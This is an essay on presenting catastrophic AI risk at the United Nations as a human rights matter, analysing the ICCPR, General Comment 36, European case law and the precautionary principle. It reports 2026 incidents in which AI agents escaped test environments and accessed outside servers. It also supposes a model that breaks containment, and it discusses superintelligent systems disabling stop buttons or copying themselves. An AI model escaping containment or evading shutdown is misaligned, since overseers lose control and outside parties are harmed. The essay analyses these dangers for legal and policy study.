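# Presenting catastrophic AI risk at the United Nations as a matter of human rights and future generations

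## What is being reframed, and the UN texts involved

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI will cause deaths or damage on a very large scale, through misuse, accident or a loss of human control. People who worry about it have mostly argued in terms of risk analysis, discussing how likely a disaster is, how bad it would be and how soon it could come. Some of them now consider taking the case to the United Nations in terms of human rights and duties to future generations. The approach is attractive because the UN already has a treaty on the right to life, several bodies that work on human rights, and a declaration on future generations, but no treaty on catastrophic AI risk.

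An advocate drafting a speech or a legal submission therefore has a choice of sentence. The same fear fits any of these:

- "There is perhaps a one-in-ten chance that advanced AI will lead to human extinction."
- "By letting companies build AI systems that nobody can reliably stop, this government is failing to protect its people's right to life."
- "A generation that gambles with the human future wrongs those who come after it, who have no say in the bet."

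The weak point of the extinction sentence is that the listener has to accept a forecast. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), legal scholars in Hong Kong, take the danger seriously but concede that scientists have reached no consensus on its probability. The right-to-life sentence shifts attention from the odds to what a government knew and what it did about it. Druzin and colleagues defend a version of that claim, arguing that states already have a duty under international law to regulate AI against the risk of extinction, even while the science is unsettled. The future-generations sentence is a complaint on behalf of people who cannot vote, sue or speak, and its force depends on whether the listener thinks the living owe them anything.

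### Loss of control and misuse

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, for example by writing and running code. Its operators normally expect to be able to correct it, switch it off, or confine it to a test environment. Loss of control means that people can no longer do any of these things and the system is acting against their interests.

A limited failure of this kind happened in July 2026. *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’* (Katanich, 2026) reported that OpenAI agents escaped the environments meant to contain them and reached servers belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software. OpenAI later said that the agents had executed code on dozens of servers and gained full access to one. This was a security breach, whereas a catastrophe would involve a more capable system with wider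 access, harm that included many deaths, and no working way to shut the system down. According to Druzin and colleagues, most experts who warn of such an outcome hold that the risk is unclear and that nobody can rule it out, but they do not call it likely.

Misuse is simpler, because a person intends the harm and AI makes it easier to carry out. A group that wanted to start an epidemic might get the expertise it lacked from a model, or attackers might use AI agents to attack a country's power grid. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a petition launched during the General Assembly session that opened in September 2025, lists engineered pandemics first among the dangers.

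Misuse and loss of control raise different problems for a legal claim. Misuse involves a killer, and governments have long had a duty to protect people from killers. In a loss of control, perhaps nobody intended harm, so a claimant has to direct the complaint at whoever built the system or allowed its release.

Existential risk is a narrower idea than catastrophic risk. Druzin and colleagues take their definition of existential risk from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who limits it to threats of premature extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's potential. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would be a catastrophe without being existential. The distinction matters mainly for the future-generations argument, because if humanity recovered from a disaster within a few decades, most later generations would inherit much the same world as before. The right to life belongs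 to each person, so a claim based on it can begin far short of extinction.

### The treaty, the declaration and the people who apply them

The *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (ICCPR) is a treaty that binds the states that have joined it. The UN General Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, adopted it in December 1966, and it came into force in March 1976. By September 2021, 173 states had joined, according to *Human Rights Committee*, a reference page from Northeastern University School of Law. The United States has ratified the Covenant. China has signed but not ratified it, so the Covenant's duties do not bind Chinese authorities.

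Article 6 of the Covenant begins, "Every human being has the inherent right to life." Under Article 2, each state undertakes "to respect and to ensure" the Covenant's rights to individuals within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction. Advocates rely on the word "ensure" because it suggests a positive obligation, meaning that states must act against threats from private parties as well as refrain from killing. The phrase about territory and jurisdiction is an obstacle for them, since a company in one country could release a system that kills people in another. Article 4 lets governments suspend some Covenant rights in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but not the right to life. Companies cannot join the Covenant, so it can reach frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, only through states that regulate them.

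Two UN bodies with confusingly similar names deal with these rights. Article 28 of the ICCPR established one of them, the Human Rights Committee. The states parties elect its eighteen members, who serve as individual experts and take no instructions from their governments. They examine states' reports, consider complaints, and publish general comments, which interpret particular articles (General Comment 36, from 2018, covers the right to life). *Giving Meaning and Effect to Human Rights*, an essay on the Committee's members, ranks authoritative interpretation as their most important contribution. Lawyers and judges cite the Committee as persuasive authority, but the Covenant gives it no power to compel states.

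The Human Rights Council is a political body made up of governments. The General Assembly created it in March 2006 to replace an older commission, adopting the resolution *Human Rights Council* (2006) by 170 votes to 4, with 3 abstentions. The Assembly elects its 47 member states by secret ballot for three-year terms. *Human Rights Council* (2017), a booklet from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), lists the seats by region: 13 each for Africa and for Asia and the Pacific, 8 for Latin America and the Caribbean, 7 for western Europe and other states, and 6 for eastern Europe. A majority of members can pass a resolution, and the African and Asia-Pacific groups together hold 26 of the 47 seats. An AI resolution could therefore pass over the objections of every Western government, including the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based. It would still be only a recommendation,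 because the Council's decisions are not legally binding.

OHCHR works under the High Commissioner for Human Rights, the UN official with principal responsibility for human rights. The General Assembly created the post in December 1993 through the resolution *High Commissioner for the promotion and protection of all human rights*. The Secretary-General appoints the High Commissioner, with the Assembly's approval, for a four-year term that can be renewed once. The High Commissioner can report, advise, make recommendations and talk to governments, but cannot give them orders. Volker Türk, an Austrian, has held the post since October 2022 and told the Council in September 2026 that advanced AI could pose an existential risk. The Assembly had renewed his term that July by 144 votes to 10, with 13 abstentions and 26 states absent (Ultes, 2026, *Vote of the UN General Assembly to reappoint Volker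 Türk*). The United States had proposed postponing the vote, according to a United Nations press release.

The *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) is the newest of these instruments. National leaders and other senior representatives agreed on it at a summit in New York that September, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote as an annex to *The Pact for the Future* (2024), a longer statement of what governments intend to do together. The Declaration defines future generations as all those that do not yet exist and will inherit the planet. It refers to their "needs and interests", a weaker phrase than "rights". It is a political commitment and is not legally binding.

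Of these texts, only the ICCPR creates legal duties, and its drafters finished it in 1966 without considering AI. The UN bodies and officials able to speak about AI today can only interpret, recommend and persuade. A rights-based campaign therefore has to rely on them to apply the ICCPR to catastrophic AI risk, though they cannot enforce that interpretation.

### Frame extension and grafting

Reframing means presenting the same concern in different terms to bring in other laws, institutions or audiences. Scholars have studied this for decades, and two of their ideas apply here.

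The sociologists David Snow, E. Burke Rochford, Steven Worden and Robert Benford, in *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (1986), asked how social movements align their account of a problem with the outlook of people they hope to recruit. A "frame" in this literature is the set of ideas people use to make sense of events. One process they identified is frame extension, in which a movement widens its frame to include matters incidental to its original aim but important to potential supporters. For example, an organisation founded to prevent loss of control of AI extends its frame when it begins to campaign on surveillance or children's safety.

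The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and "systematic human rights violations" in the same sentence, then warns that human control will become harder to exert. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, which are prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit under any circumstances.

Political scientist Richard Price supplied the other idea in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), his study of the campaign that won the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. He used the word "grafting" for how campaigners attach a new norm to one that people already accept. Armies had long accepted the rule that they must distinguish soldiers from civilians. A buried mine explodes under whoever steps on it, so campaigners could present the ban as a consequence of a rule that governments had already endorsed.

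Advocates who make a right-to-life claim about AI try to do the same thing, with Article 6 as the established norm. They can build on a report the UN human rights office published in June 2026 on states' human rights obligations throughout the life cycle of AI systems. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre summarised the report on its page *artificial intelligence (AI)*. Advocates who want governments to guard against loss of control can ask that these obligations cover that harm too.

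Extension concerns who joins a campaign, while grafting concerns the basis for its demand. Either can occur without the other. The Red Lines petition has a wide range of supporters, but its central appeal does not base the demand on any particular right. Druzin and colleagues set out a legal basis for a duty to regulate but leave recruiting allies to others.

Grafting is harder for catastrophic AI risk than it was for landmines. Mines had already maimed a great many people when the campaign against them began, and no one doubted that the laws of war applied to weapons. An advocate who invokes the right to life against catastrophic AI risk has no comparable victims to point to, and must first persuade people that the right covers a harm whose probability is disputed.

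### What the new language might gain, and its price

Advocates hope for three things from the new vocabulary, and each can fail while the others succeed.

Presenting AI risk as a human rights matter can give it legitimacy with people who would otherwise dismiss it. Many diplomats regard extinction by AI as science fiction, but the Human Rights Council in Geneva routinely deals with the right to life. It is unclear how much the framing adds, though, because senior politicians were already talking about extinction without it. Druzin and colleagues recall that Oliver Dowden, then the UK's Deputy Prime Minister, told the General Assembly in September 2023 that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, spoke of an "existential threat" from AI at Davos four months later. The legitimacy could also be lost if human rights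 lawyers conclude that the claim stretches Article 6 too far, and its sponsors may then look opportunistic as well as alarmist.

Druzin and colleagues want legal traction, which means that somebody has a duty and that some institution may ask whether they have met it. They reason that if the duty to regulate already exists, the basic legal framework is in place and nobody needs to wait for states to negotiate a new one. But the claim must then take a form the law can handle. A lawyer will want to know whose life is at risk, which state has jurisdiction, and what measures it could reasonably have taken. Those questions are hard to answer for a danger to everyone at once from a system that does not yet exist, so a claimant may end up winning on a smaller, more tractable harm. A claimant can also lose outright and leave behind an unfavourable ruling for governments to cite.

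A coalition brings in supporters, money and votes from outside the group originally worried about catastrophic AI risk. The signatories of the Red Lines petition include Mary Robinson, a former High Commissioner for Human Rights, and the director general of Reporters Without Borders, alongside AI scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and the campaign group PauseAI. But allies have their own priorities. When Türk called for guarantees on the safety of advanced AI in September 2026, he also asked the Council, as Katanich reported, to consider AI's effects on employment, democracy and the environment. These are serious issues, and they compete with loss of control for negotiators' time. Rights language may also repel potential partners, because a government that resents UN scrutiny of its prisons or elections has a reason to resist a safety proposal that comes through the same office.

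### The test

The gains matter only if the new language leads states or companies to do something about catastrophic risk that they would not otherwise do, which has yet to be established.

"Something" here means conduct that bears on catastrophic risk, such as a government requiring independent tests before a company releases a powerful model, a company holding a model back, or a group of states signing a treaty with red lines and inspections. A speech or a Council resolution counts to the extent that it leads to such steps. A campaign that used human rights arguments to win a better privacy law would not count, though it would have done some good.

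The hardest condition to show is "would not otherwise do". The July 2026 breach by itself renewed calls for tighter oversight, so a government that legislates in 2027 may be reacting to the break-in, its voters or a rival power, and may mention human rights only in the preamble. Nobody can observe the same government with and without the argument. The closest substitutes are older campaigns on climate change and nuclear weapons that made a similar change of language, and experiments that give different people different versions of the same message.

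## The right-to-life argument, step by step

The fullest legal case for treating catastrophic AI risk as a right-to-life matter is a 2025 article by Druzin and colleagues in the *Michigan Journal of International Law*. Few lawyers have worked on the subject, so the argument has had little testing. Sancin (2024), introducing a set of papers on AI and the right to life in *Agora*, observed that most writing on AI and human rights covers topics such as privacy, free expression and discrimination, and that in-depth research on the right to life was missing.

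Druzin and colleagues do not number their steps, but there are six:

1. International law protects everyone's life, through treaties and through custom.
2. States must prevent threats to life as well as refrain from killing.
3. The duty applies even when the threat does not come from a human being.
4. A state must therefore control the private AI developers on its territory, although human rights treaties do not bind the companies themselves.
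5. The duty extends to people in other countries whom those developers endanger.
6. Where the possible harm is grave and irreversible, a state must act before scientists agree on how likely it is.

The duty to prevent threats is well established. Many governments dispute the duty to people abroad. The extinction argument depends mostly on the claim about scientific uncertainty, which can be challenged on several grounds.

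### The duty to protect life

The right to life in Article 6 of the ICCPR also appears in the European, American and African human rights treaties. Druzin and colleagues add that states recognise the right so widely that it has become customary international law, which binds even states that have not joined a treaty on the subject. Amnesty International (2021), citing a UN special rapporteur, agrees. This matters for China, which has leading AI developers and has not ratified the ICCPR. But the customary rule is best established for the ban on arbitrary killing. More detailed duties, such as supervising companies or preparing for disasters, come from committees and courts interpreting particular treaties, and it would be much harder to show that China has accepted those duties as custom.

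The main authority for the duty to prevent threats is the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, which interprets Article 6. The article requires the law to protect life. The Committee reads this together with the general duty to "ensure" Covenant rights, and concludes that states must act against threats from private people and organisations. The standard is due diligence, so a state is in breach if it failed to take reasonable measures, not simply because someone died. Seven of the comment's paragraphs are relevant to AI.

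| Paragraph | What the Committee wrote | Bearing on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | States must exercise due diligence against killings by private parties. The duty extends to reasonably foreseeable threats, and a state can breach it even if nobody dies. | A claimant need not wait for a catastrophe. |
| 21 | States must take reasonable measures against foreseeable threats from private parties, provided the burden on the state is not disproportionate. | This covers developers, but a government can plead cost. |
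| 22 | States must ensure that activities on their territory, including those of companies, respect the right to life of people abroad whom they affect directly and foreseeably. | This reaches the host state of a developer whose model does harm elsewhere. |
| 26 | States should address general conditions that threaten life. They should also, when necessary, plan for disasters such as earthquakes, radioactive accidents and massive cyberattacks that disrupt essential services. | A cyberattack is a plausible AI disaster, though the planning is for preparedness more than prevention. |
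| 62 | States should protect the environment and, among other things, pay due regard to the precautionary approach. | This is the comment's only mention of the precautionary approach, and it concerns the environment. |
| 65 | States should not develop and operate autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgment without first establishing that their use conforms with Article 6. | This is the closest the Committee comes to AI, but it covers only weapons. |
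| 66 | States must stop the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, including to private groups. | This is relevant if a model could help someone make a biological weapon. |

The verbs in the table are the Committee's own or close to them. It wrote "must" or "obligation" about private killers and companies, and "should" about social conditions and the environment, so a claim that relies on paragraphs 7, 21 and 22 is stronger than one that relies on 26 or 62. Paragraph 65 appeals to AI safety advocates because it puts the onus on whoever wants to build the system. They can apply it to a chatbot or a coding agent only by analogy, because the Committee's reason was that autonomous weapons lack human compassion and judgment.

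Druzin and colleagues infer that the duty to protect life would cover a rogue AI system that nobody controls, because the duty already extends to threats that do not come from a human being. They cite *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), a case about deadly mudslides in a Caucasus town, in which the European Court of Human Rights held that a natural disaster can trigger the duty. They also cite the diseases and environmental damage in paragraph 26. The inference seems right, but advocates may not need it, because until a system escapes, the danger comes from a company that is building or releasing it, and paragraph 21 already deals with companies.

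### Companies and their host states

Since the ICCPR does not bind companies, the nearest thing to a global standard for them is the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under these principles, companies have a "responsibility to respect" human rights, which means they should avoid causing or contributing to harm, address it when it happens, and try to prevent harm directly linked to their operations. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a legal obligation. They think international law may one day bind companies directly but does not yet.

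Human rights law, on the other hand, routinely requires states to supervise private firms. In paragraph 21, the UN Human Rights Committee lists private transport companies, hospitals and security firms among the businesses that states must supervise, continuously if necessary. Nothing suggests that a frontier developer would be exempt.

If a government writes weak rules and a developer follows them, only the government has violated international law. The developer can carry on until the government changes the rules. A few countries host most of the frontier developers, so claims that succeeded only in other countries would leave most of the risk in place.

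Druzin and colleagues find one way for human rights law to affect developers personally. The duty to protect life includes a duty to investigate deaths and prosecute those responsible. They argue that a designer who knew a system was unpredictable and gravely dangerous, and went ahead anyway, should bear heightened responsibility. As the article largely concedes, the threat of prosecution could deter people only from disasters after which courts would still function.

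Governments also build and use AI themselves, especially in their armed forces. When they do, the older duty not to kill arbitrarily applies to them directly. Druzin and colleagues argue that no research or defence purpose could be proportionate to human extinction. That is hard to dispute, but it does not settle how much risk of extinction a state may take.

### People in other countries

A duty owed only to people at home would exclude most of the potential victims of a widely used model. Under paragraph 63 of the general comment, a state owes its duty to everyone whose enjoyment of the right to life is within its power or effective control. According to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018), this arguably widens the usual test, which requires control over the person. Druzin and colleagues also cite a 2017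 advisory opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights that states can be responsible when activities on their territory cause significant damage to people abroad. They think the same principle clearly covers AI.

Several governments objected to the Committee's text while it was still being drafted. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3547th meeting* (2018) records how Yuval Shany, the member in charge of the text, went through their objections in October 2018. The United States opposed any application of the Covenant outside its territory, arguing that a person must be both on American territory and under American jurisdiction to be covered. France and Norway said that the Committee was going further than the European Court of Human Rights. Canada wanted it to respect the sovereignty of other states. The Committee went ahead anyway and even dropped the draft's requirement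 that the impact on people abroad be "significant".

An advocate can therefore quote the Committee for this step, but the United States has already said it does not accept the Committee's view. The impact still has to be direct. Suppose a company in one country releases a model, a criminal in a second country misuses it, and people die in a third. The first country's government would argue that its failure to regulate was only a remote cause of the deaths, and it might persuade a tribunal.

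### Immediate risks and foreseeable ones

The strictest test of how much evidence of danger a claimant needs comes from *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998). A teacher obsessed with a pupil had shot the boy and killed his father, and the family complained that the police had failed to act on warning signs. The European Court of Human Rights held that the authorities breach the right to life in such a case if they knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person. The family did not meet that test, and neither would somebody who fears a loss of control over AI at an unknown date, with all of humanity as the potential victims.

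The UN Human Rights Committee refers to "reasonably foreseeable threats" and does not require them to be immediate. In a climate complaint against Australia, it considered harm ten to fifteen years away. Druzin and colleagues treat *Osman* as the restrictive approach and the Committee's as the better one. The contrast is less sharp than they suggest, because the Committee cites *Osman* in a note to paragraph 7 to support its own due diligence duty. A government could argue that the Committee meant something close to the *Osman* test, at least for threats from private individuals.

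The best reply is that *Osman* was about police protection for particular people, and that the European Court is less strict about dangerous activities that put the public at risk. Druzin and colleagues cite rulings about a waste site and a reservoir, both close to people's homes, where the duty existed although the threat was only potential. They also rely on *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), which concerned the use of cyanide to extract gold near a residential area. The Court referred to the precautionary principle and found that Romania had not seriously assessed the risks or told the public about them. The case is a useful precedent for a duty to assess a hazardous industry, but the Court found a breach of the right to private and family life, not the right to life, and nobody disputed that cyanide is poisonous.

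A more recent judgment, the European Court of Human Rights' *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (January 2025), helps advocates more. It concerned the illegal dumping and burning of waste around Naples. According to ECHR Blog's *A Landmark Judgment* (2025), the Court for the first time applied the state's positive obligations under the right to life to large-scale pollution. The Court still required a "real and imminent" risk, but said a risk is real if it is serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable, and that imminence involves closeness in place and time. Strasbourg Observers reported that residents did not have to prove that pollution had caused their own illnesses. The Court accepted studies showing a danger of death across the exposed population, which Verfassungsblog (2025) called a major shift.

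That would spare an AI claimant from having to show exactly who will die. But the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *In the Land of Fires Italy has violated the right to life* pointed out that Italy did not contest that dioxin and heavy metals cause fatal disease. Italy argued only about certain applicants. A government defending its AI policy would contest the danger itself, and could question whether anyone can "ascertain" anything about extinction by AI.

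The Court has since been more cautious. In May 2025 it decided *L.F. and Others v. Italy*, a case about long-term pollution near Salerno. According to *Is Article 8 Enough?* (Radina, 2025), the Court applied the precautionary principle flexibly and found a breach of the right to private and family life, but declined to examine the right to life.

### Whether precaution is a general principle of law

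The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under it, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Druzin and colleagues' argument requires the principle to apply well beyond the environment, and they argue that it now does, as a general principle of international law.

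The precautionary principle has a fair amount of support in existing law. Treaties on chemicals and biotechnology contain versions of it, and World Trade Organization rules let governments adopt provisional food-safety measures when the science is incomplete. A European Union court has applied it to health and consumer safety. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law.

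The contrary authorities are mostly in the article's footnotes. In 1998, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body said that the precautionary principle still awaited authoritative formulation, at least outside environmental law. A WTO panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary international law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that, in general international law, the principle applied only to the environment.

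The International Court of Justice has since strengthened the precautionary principle in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Foster, in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, read the Court as saying unequivocally that precaution applies where the science is uncertain. Völkerrechtsblog quoted the passage in which the Court treats precaution as part of due diligence and says that a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". That wording would help a claimant in an AI case. But the Court was discussing the duty to prevent significant environmental harm, so the opinion gives little direct support for extending the principle to software.

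The Human Rights Committee was also more hesitant than Druzin and colleagues imply when they describe paragraph 62 as an explicit endorsement of precaution. During the drafting, one member, Olivier de Frouville, said that "pay due regard to" was too weak and proposed "implement" or "comply with". Shany answered that precaution was controversial in international law and that a number of states had objected to including it, as the UN Human Rights Committee recorded. De Frouville called precaution a cornerstone of international law and said he had seen no strong objections. The Committee kept "pay due regard to". Druzin and colleagues quote Shany as saying that states must deal with the causes of a violation and cannot wait until the last minute, but he did not think the law supported stronger wording on precaution, even for the environment.

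Even if precaution applies to AI, lawyers disagree about what it requires. On the weakest reading, it only permits regulation, so a state can restrict a product on uncertain evidence and defend the restriction if a trading partner complains. On a stronger reading, it obliges the state to act. The strongest reading reverses the burden of proof, so developers would have to show that a model is safe before selling it. Druzin and colleagues find this logical because developers know most about their own systems, but they admit that the reversal lacks sufficient international support. The International Court of Justice declined to infer such a reversal in a 2010 case about pulp mills.

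Advocates could leave out the general principle and rely on due diligence alone. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice explained that the standard of diligence depends on factors including the risk of harm, its urgency and the state of scientific knowledge. On that basis, a government ought to take more care over a possible catastrophe than over a minor hazard. But the Court set a stringent standard for climate change partly because scientists were so confident about it, and advocates cannot claim the same scientific confidence about extinction by AI.

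### Whether a disputed danger is foreseeable

Druzin and colleagues list extinction by AI among the risks whose existence scientists dispute. They also cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Does this evidence make the danger reasonably foreseeable?

A threat can be foreseeable without being likely. Governments regulate nuclear reactors to prevent meltdowns that they consider improbable. But engineers can describe how a meltdown happens, whereas the path from an AI model to human extinction includes several steps that nobody has observed. Whether the threat from AI counts as foreseeable probably depends on which harm the claimant has in mind. States already plan for cyberattacks on essential services, and they have long known that somebody might start an epidemic deliberately.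 A model that makes either easier adds to a threat that governments recognise. Extinction after a loss of control over AI is much harder to call foreseeable.

The incidents of 2026 support part of this argument. Several times that year, including in the Hugging Face breach, AI models undergoing tests entered real computer systems belonging to outside organisations. Nobody can now say that a model getting out of its test environment has no basis in reality, as the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, said of scenarios such as "computer models spun out of control" when it opposed a California safety bill in 2024. Once the incidents were public, a host government could hardly claim that it had no reason to look into how developers contain their models.

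These incidents are weaker evidence about deaths, because an intrusion into a software company's servers does not by itself endanger anyone's life. A tribunal might treat the incidents as near misses. They would then support a duty to demand secure testing, incident reports and proper investigations, but would do little to show that extinction is foreseeable.

Developers' own warnings are good evidence that a government knew of the concern about existential risk from AI, but poorer evidence that the concern is correct. Druzin and colleagues list Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, among the people who have expressed this worry. Both have seen systems that officials have not, and both had a commercial reason to keep quiet. Druzin and colleagues also cite a 2016 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on electronic cigarettes, which required authorities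 to act once they became aware of "serious scientific information" about possible health risks from a fairly new product. A government's lawyers would reply that an executive's opinion is not scientific information, and that officials cannot tell from a general warning of extinction what they should prevent.

### What a government would have to do

According to Druzin and colleagues, a state has to keep assessing the risks and have laws and institutions that effectively deter threats to life. Borrowing from *Budayeva*, they add that the rules should cover the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of a dangerous activity, and should require those who carry it out to take practical steps to protect the public. They leave the specific form of AI regulation to others.

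Their article does mention some candidates. The California bill would have required developers to build in a full shutdown capability before training a model and to assess, before releasing it, whether it could cause mass casualties or other critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system, for instance with a stop button.

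Druzin and colleagues doubt that a stop button would work on a superintelligent system, which might copy itself elsewhere or disable the button. If they are right, no ordinary safety rule would be adequate, and due diligence would point towards a ban. They come close to calling for one, arguing that no AI product should go on the market until its potential adverse effects, including any existential threat, are fully understood. A human rights body is very unlikely to go that far, because governments have discretion in how they protect life, and paragraph 21 requires only reasonable measures that do not burden the state disproportionately.

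A government with no rules for frontier AI developers would struggle to answer a right-to-life claim. One that required some testing, made companies report serious incidents and gave a regulator power to intervene could probably defend itself, even if most AI safety researchers thought its rules inadequate. So a successful claim would be more likely to produce a minimum standard of regulation than a ban on building certain systems.

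### The benefits that precaution might cost

John McGinnis, a law professor whose work Druzin and colleagues discuss, thinks there is currently "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk. He argues that the benefits of continued progress are certain, while experts have not agreed that the danger exists. He wants regulators to wait until they know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, of a technology think tank, similarly warned that a precautionary approach would limit innovation and harm economic growth.

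McGinnis's objection is stronger when applied to the right to life. If AI speeds up the discovery of medicines, a rule that delays AI could also lead to deaths. Druzin and colleagues accept that AI may help states fulfil the right to life, and cite a 2021 recommendation in which UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, encouraged governments to use AI for health. A government could therefore present its refusal to regulate AI as protecting life.

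Druzin and colleagues answer McGinnis with one of his own sources, *Laws of Fear* (2005). In it, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised strong forms of the precautionary principle as paralysing, because they would forbid regulation and inaction alike. But he made an exception, which he called the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. He thought a large margin of safety makes sense in such cases, and wanted regulators to achieve it by the least costly means. Druzin and colleagues connect this cost requirement with the term "cost-effective" in the Rio Declaration. Under a cost-effectiveness test, regulators take the aim of reducing the danger as given and look for the cheapest way to do it, whereas a cost-benefit test can lead them to conclude that the aim is not worth pursuing.

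This means that McGinnis cannot count on Sunstein's support where catastrophe is a real possibility. But McGinnis disputes that AI belongs in that category, and the argument so far does not show that it does. A principle that applied whenever some experts were alarmed would cover many technologies. The requirement to use the cheapest means also favours tests and shutdown rules over a moratorium.

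The main disagreement is over the value of waiting. McGinnis expects regulators to learn more before the danger becomes pressing. Druzin and colleagues fear that humanity will have only one chance, since a loss of control might be impossible to reverse. The 2026 incidents provide some of the knowledge that McGinnis, writing in 2022, wanted regulators to have. They support acting now on containment, though they do not show how much time is left.

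### A complaint against a host state

A made-up case shows how the steps fit together. A frontier developer is based in a country that has ratified the ICCPR and allows individuals to complain to the Human Rights Committee. Independent testers warn the government that the company's new model has twice broken out of its test environment and can plan attacks on electricity networks. No law requires a licence or a safety test, the government does nothing, and the company releases the model. A criminal gang uses it to cut the power to a border region in midwinter, and several people who depend on ventilators at home die, some of them in the neighbouring country. Their families then complain to the Committee.

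**Duty.** This step is easy to establish because paragraph 21 required the state to take reasonable measures against foreseeable threats from private parties, and both the developer and the gang are private parties.

**Knowledge.** The testers' report makes the case strong. It named a model, a weakness and a type of target, and the UN Human Rights Committee had already listed massive cyberattacks among the disasters that states should prepare for. If the families had only speeches by worried scientists, the government could say it had no particular threat to respond to. Even with the report, the families might fail the *Osman* test, because nobody knew when the gang would strike or whom the power cut would kill.

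The government took no measures, so it cannot argue that it made a reasonable choice among several options. It could still argue that regulation would have been disproportionately expensive or would have driven the company abroad, but that is a weak answer to a complaint that it did not even ask the company for an explanation.

**Causation.** Investigators could trace the deaths to the power cut and the power cut to the gang. The government would then argue that the gang could have used a different model, perhaps a foreign one that anybody can download. This might be the most damaging point in the case. Under *Cannavacciuolo*, residents did not have to link their own illnesses to the waste, but the families would still have to show that a licence or a safety test would have made a difference. Their best argument would be that this model was unusually capable and that testing would have revealed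 a fault the company could have fixed.

**Jurisdiction.** Families inside the country can establish jurisdiction without difficulty. Families across the border must rely on paragraph 22 and show that the effect on them was direct and reasonably foreseeable. This would be easier to show if one power network served both sides of the border. If the host country were the United States, it would deny that it had any obligations under the Covenant to the families across the border.

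A resident might instead complain before any attack, fearing that the company will lose control of the model. Paragraph 7 allows for a breach without a death, but the resident must show a personal stake, which earlier claimants have found difficult even with much more local dangers. Druzin and colleagues mention a 1997 case in which people living near a Swiss power station could not establish that renewing its licence put them in specific, grave and imminent danger. In *Cannavacciuolo*, the European Court of Human Rights rejected the complaints of nine applicants because neither they nor their relatives had lived in one of the 90 municipalities on Italy's official list. Some of the excluded places were surrounded by listed municipalities, but the Court said it lacked the evidence to conclude that the pollution had affected them.

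Someone who fears extinction has no such list, so a careful lawyer would probably base the complaint on the power cut or a pandemic, and mention extinction only as a reason the government should have taken more care.

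## The future-generations argument, step by step

The argument from future generations requires less legal proof than a complaint about the right to life, but it also has less legal force. Future people's lives will depend on what governments do now, and their interests count. Governments accepted this in the 2024 *Declaration on Future Generations*. A loss of control over AI could severely and permanently damage those interests, so governments ought to guard against it.

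Few people would dispute that later generations matter. *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations* (Hale, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey finding that 81 of 196 national constitutions gave future generations some recognition by 2021. But the argument has two problems. Governments accepted rather less in the Declaration on Future Generations than its title suggests, and extinction, the outcome many advocates fear most, would leave no future generations to be wronged.

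### What governments agreed to

The Declaration defines future generations as those that do not yet exist, which leaves out today's children. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had recommended this definition in a policy brief, *To Think and Act for Future Generations* (2023), arguing that young people deserve their own say in decisions.

The exclusion matters more for AI than for climate change. Much of the damage from greenhouse gases will fall on people born decades or centuries from now. If an AI disaster came in the 2030s, nearly everyone it killed would be someone who is alive today, and the right to life would cover them. The future-generations argument adds only the people born later into a damaged world and those who would never be born.

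Hale and colleagues had urged diplomats to keep the United Nations text to four themes and to resist a long list of "parochial interests and pet issues". The diplomats included such a list anyway. The text has ten guiding principles, thirteen commitments and nine actions, on subjects that include migration, gender equality, physical education and the return of looted art.

One principle and one commitment deal with technology. The principle calls for "responsible and ethical use of science, technology and innovation", with the stated purpose of open development and a narrower digital divide. The commitment is more useful to an AI safety advocate, because in it governments pledge to harness the benefits of "existing, new and emerging technologies" and to "mitigate the associated risks" through effective, inclusive and equitable governance at all levels. AI is plainly an emerging technology,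 and loss of control is one of its risks. But in the same sentence governments promise to promote the transfer of technology to developing countries. A delegate who wants advanced AI in their own country can quote that promise against any proposal to restrict it.

The Declaration does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", "catastrophic" or "existential". The nearest equivalents are in the list of actions, where governments undertake to prepare for "future global shocks, crises and challenges" and to develop "stronger anticipatory risk analyses". The preamble also states that the "decisions, actions and inactions" of the living have effects that multiply across generations. The word "inactions" is helpful because the usual complaint about AI is one of inaction.

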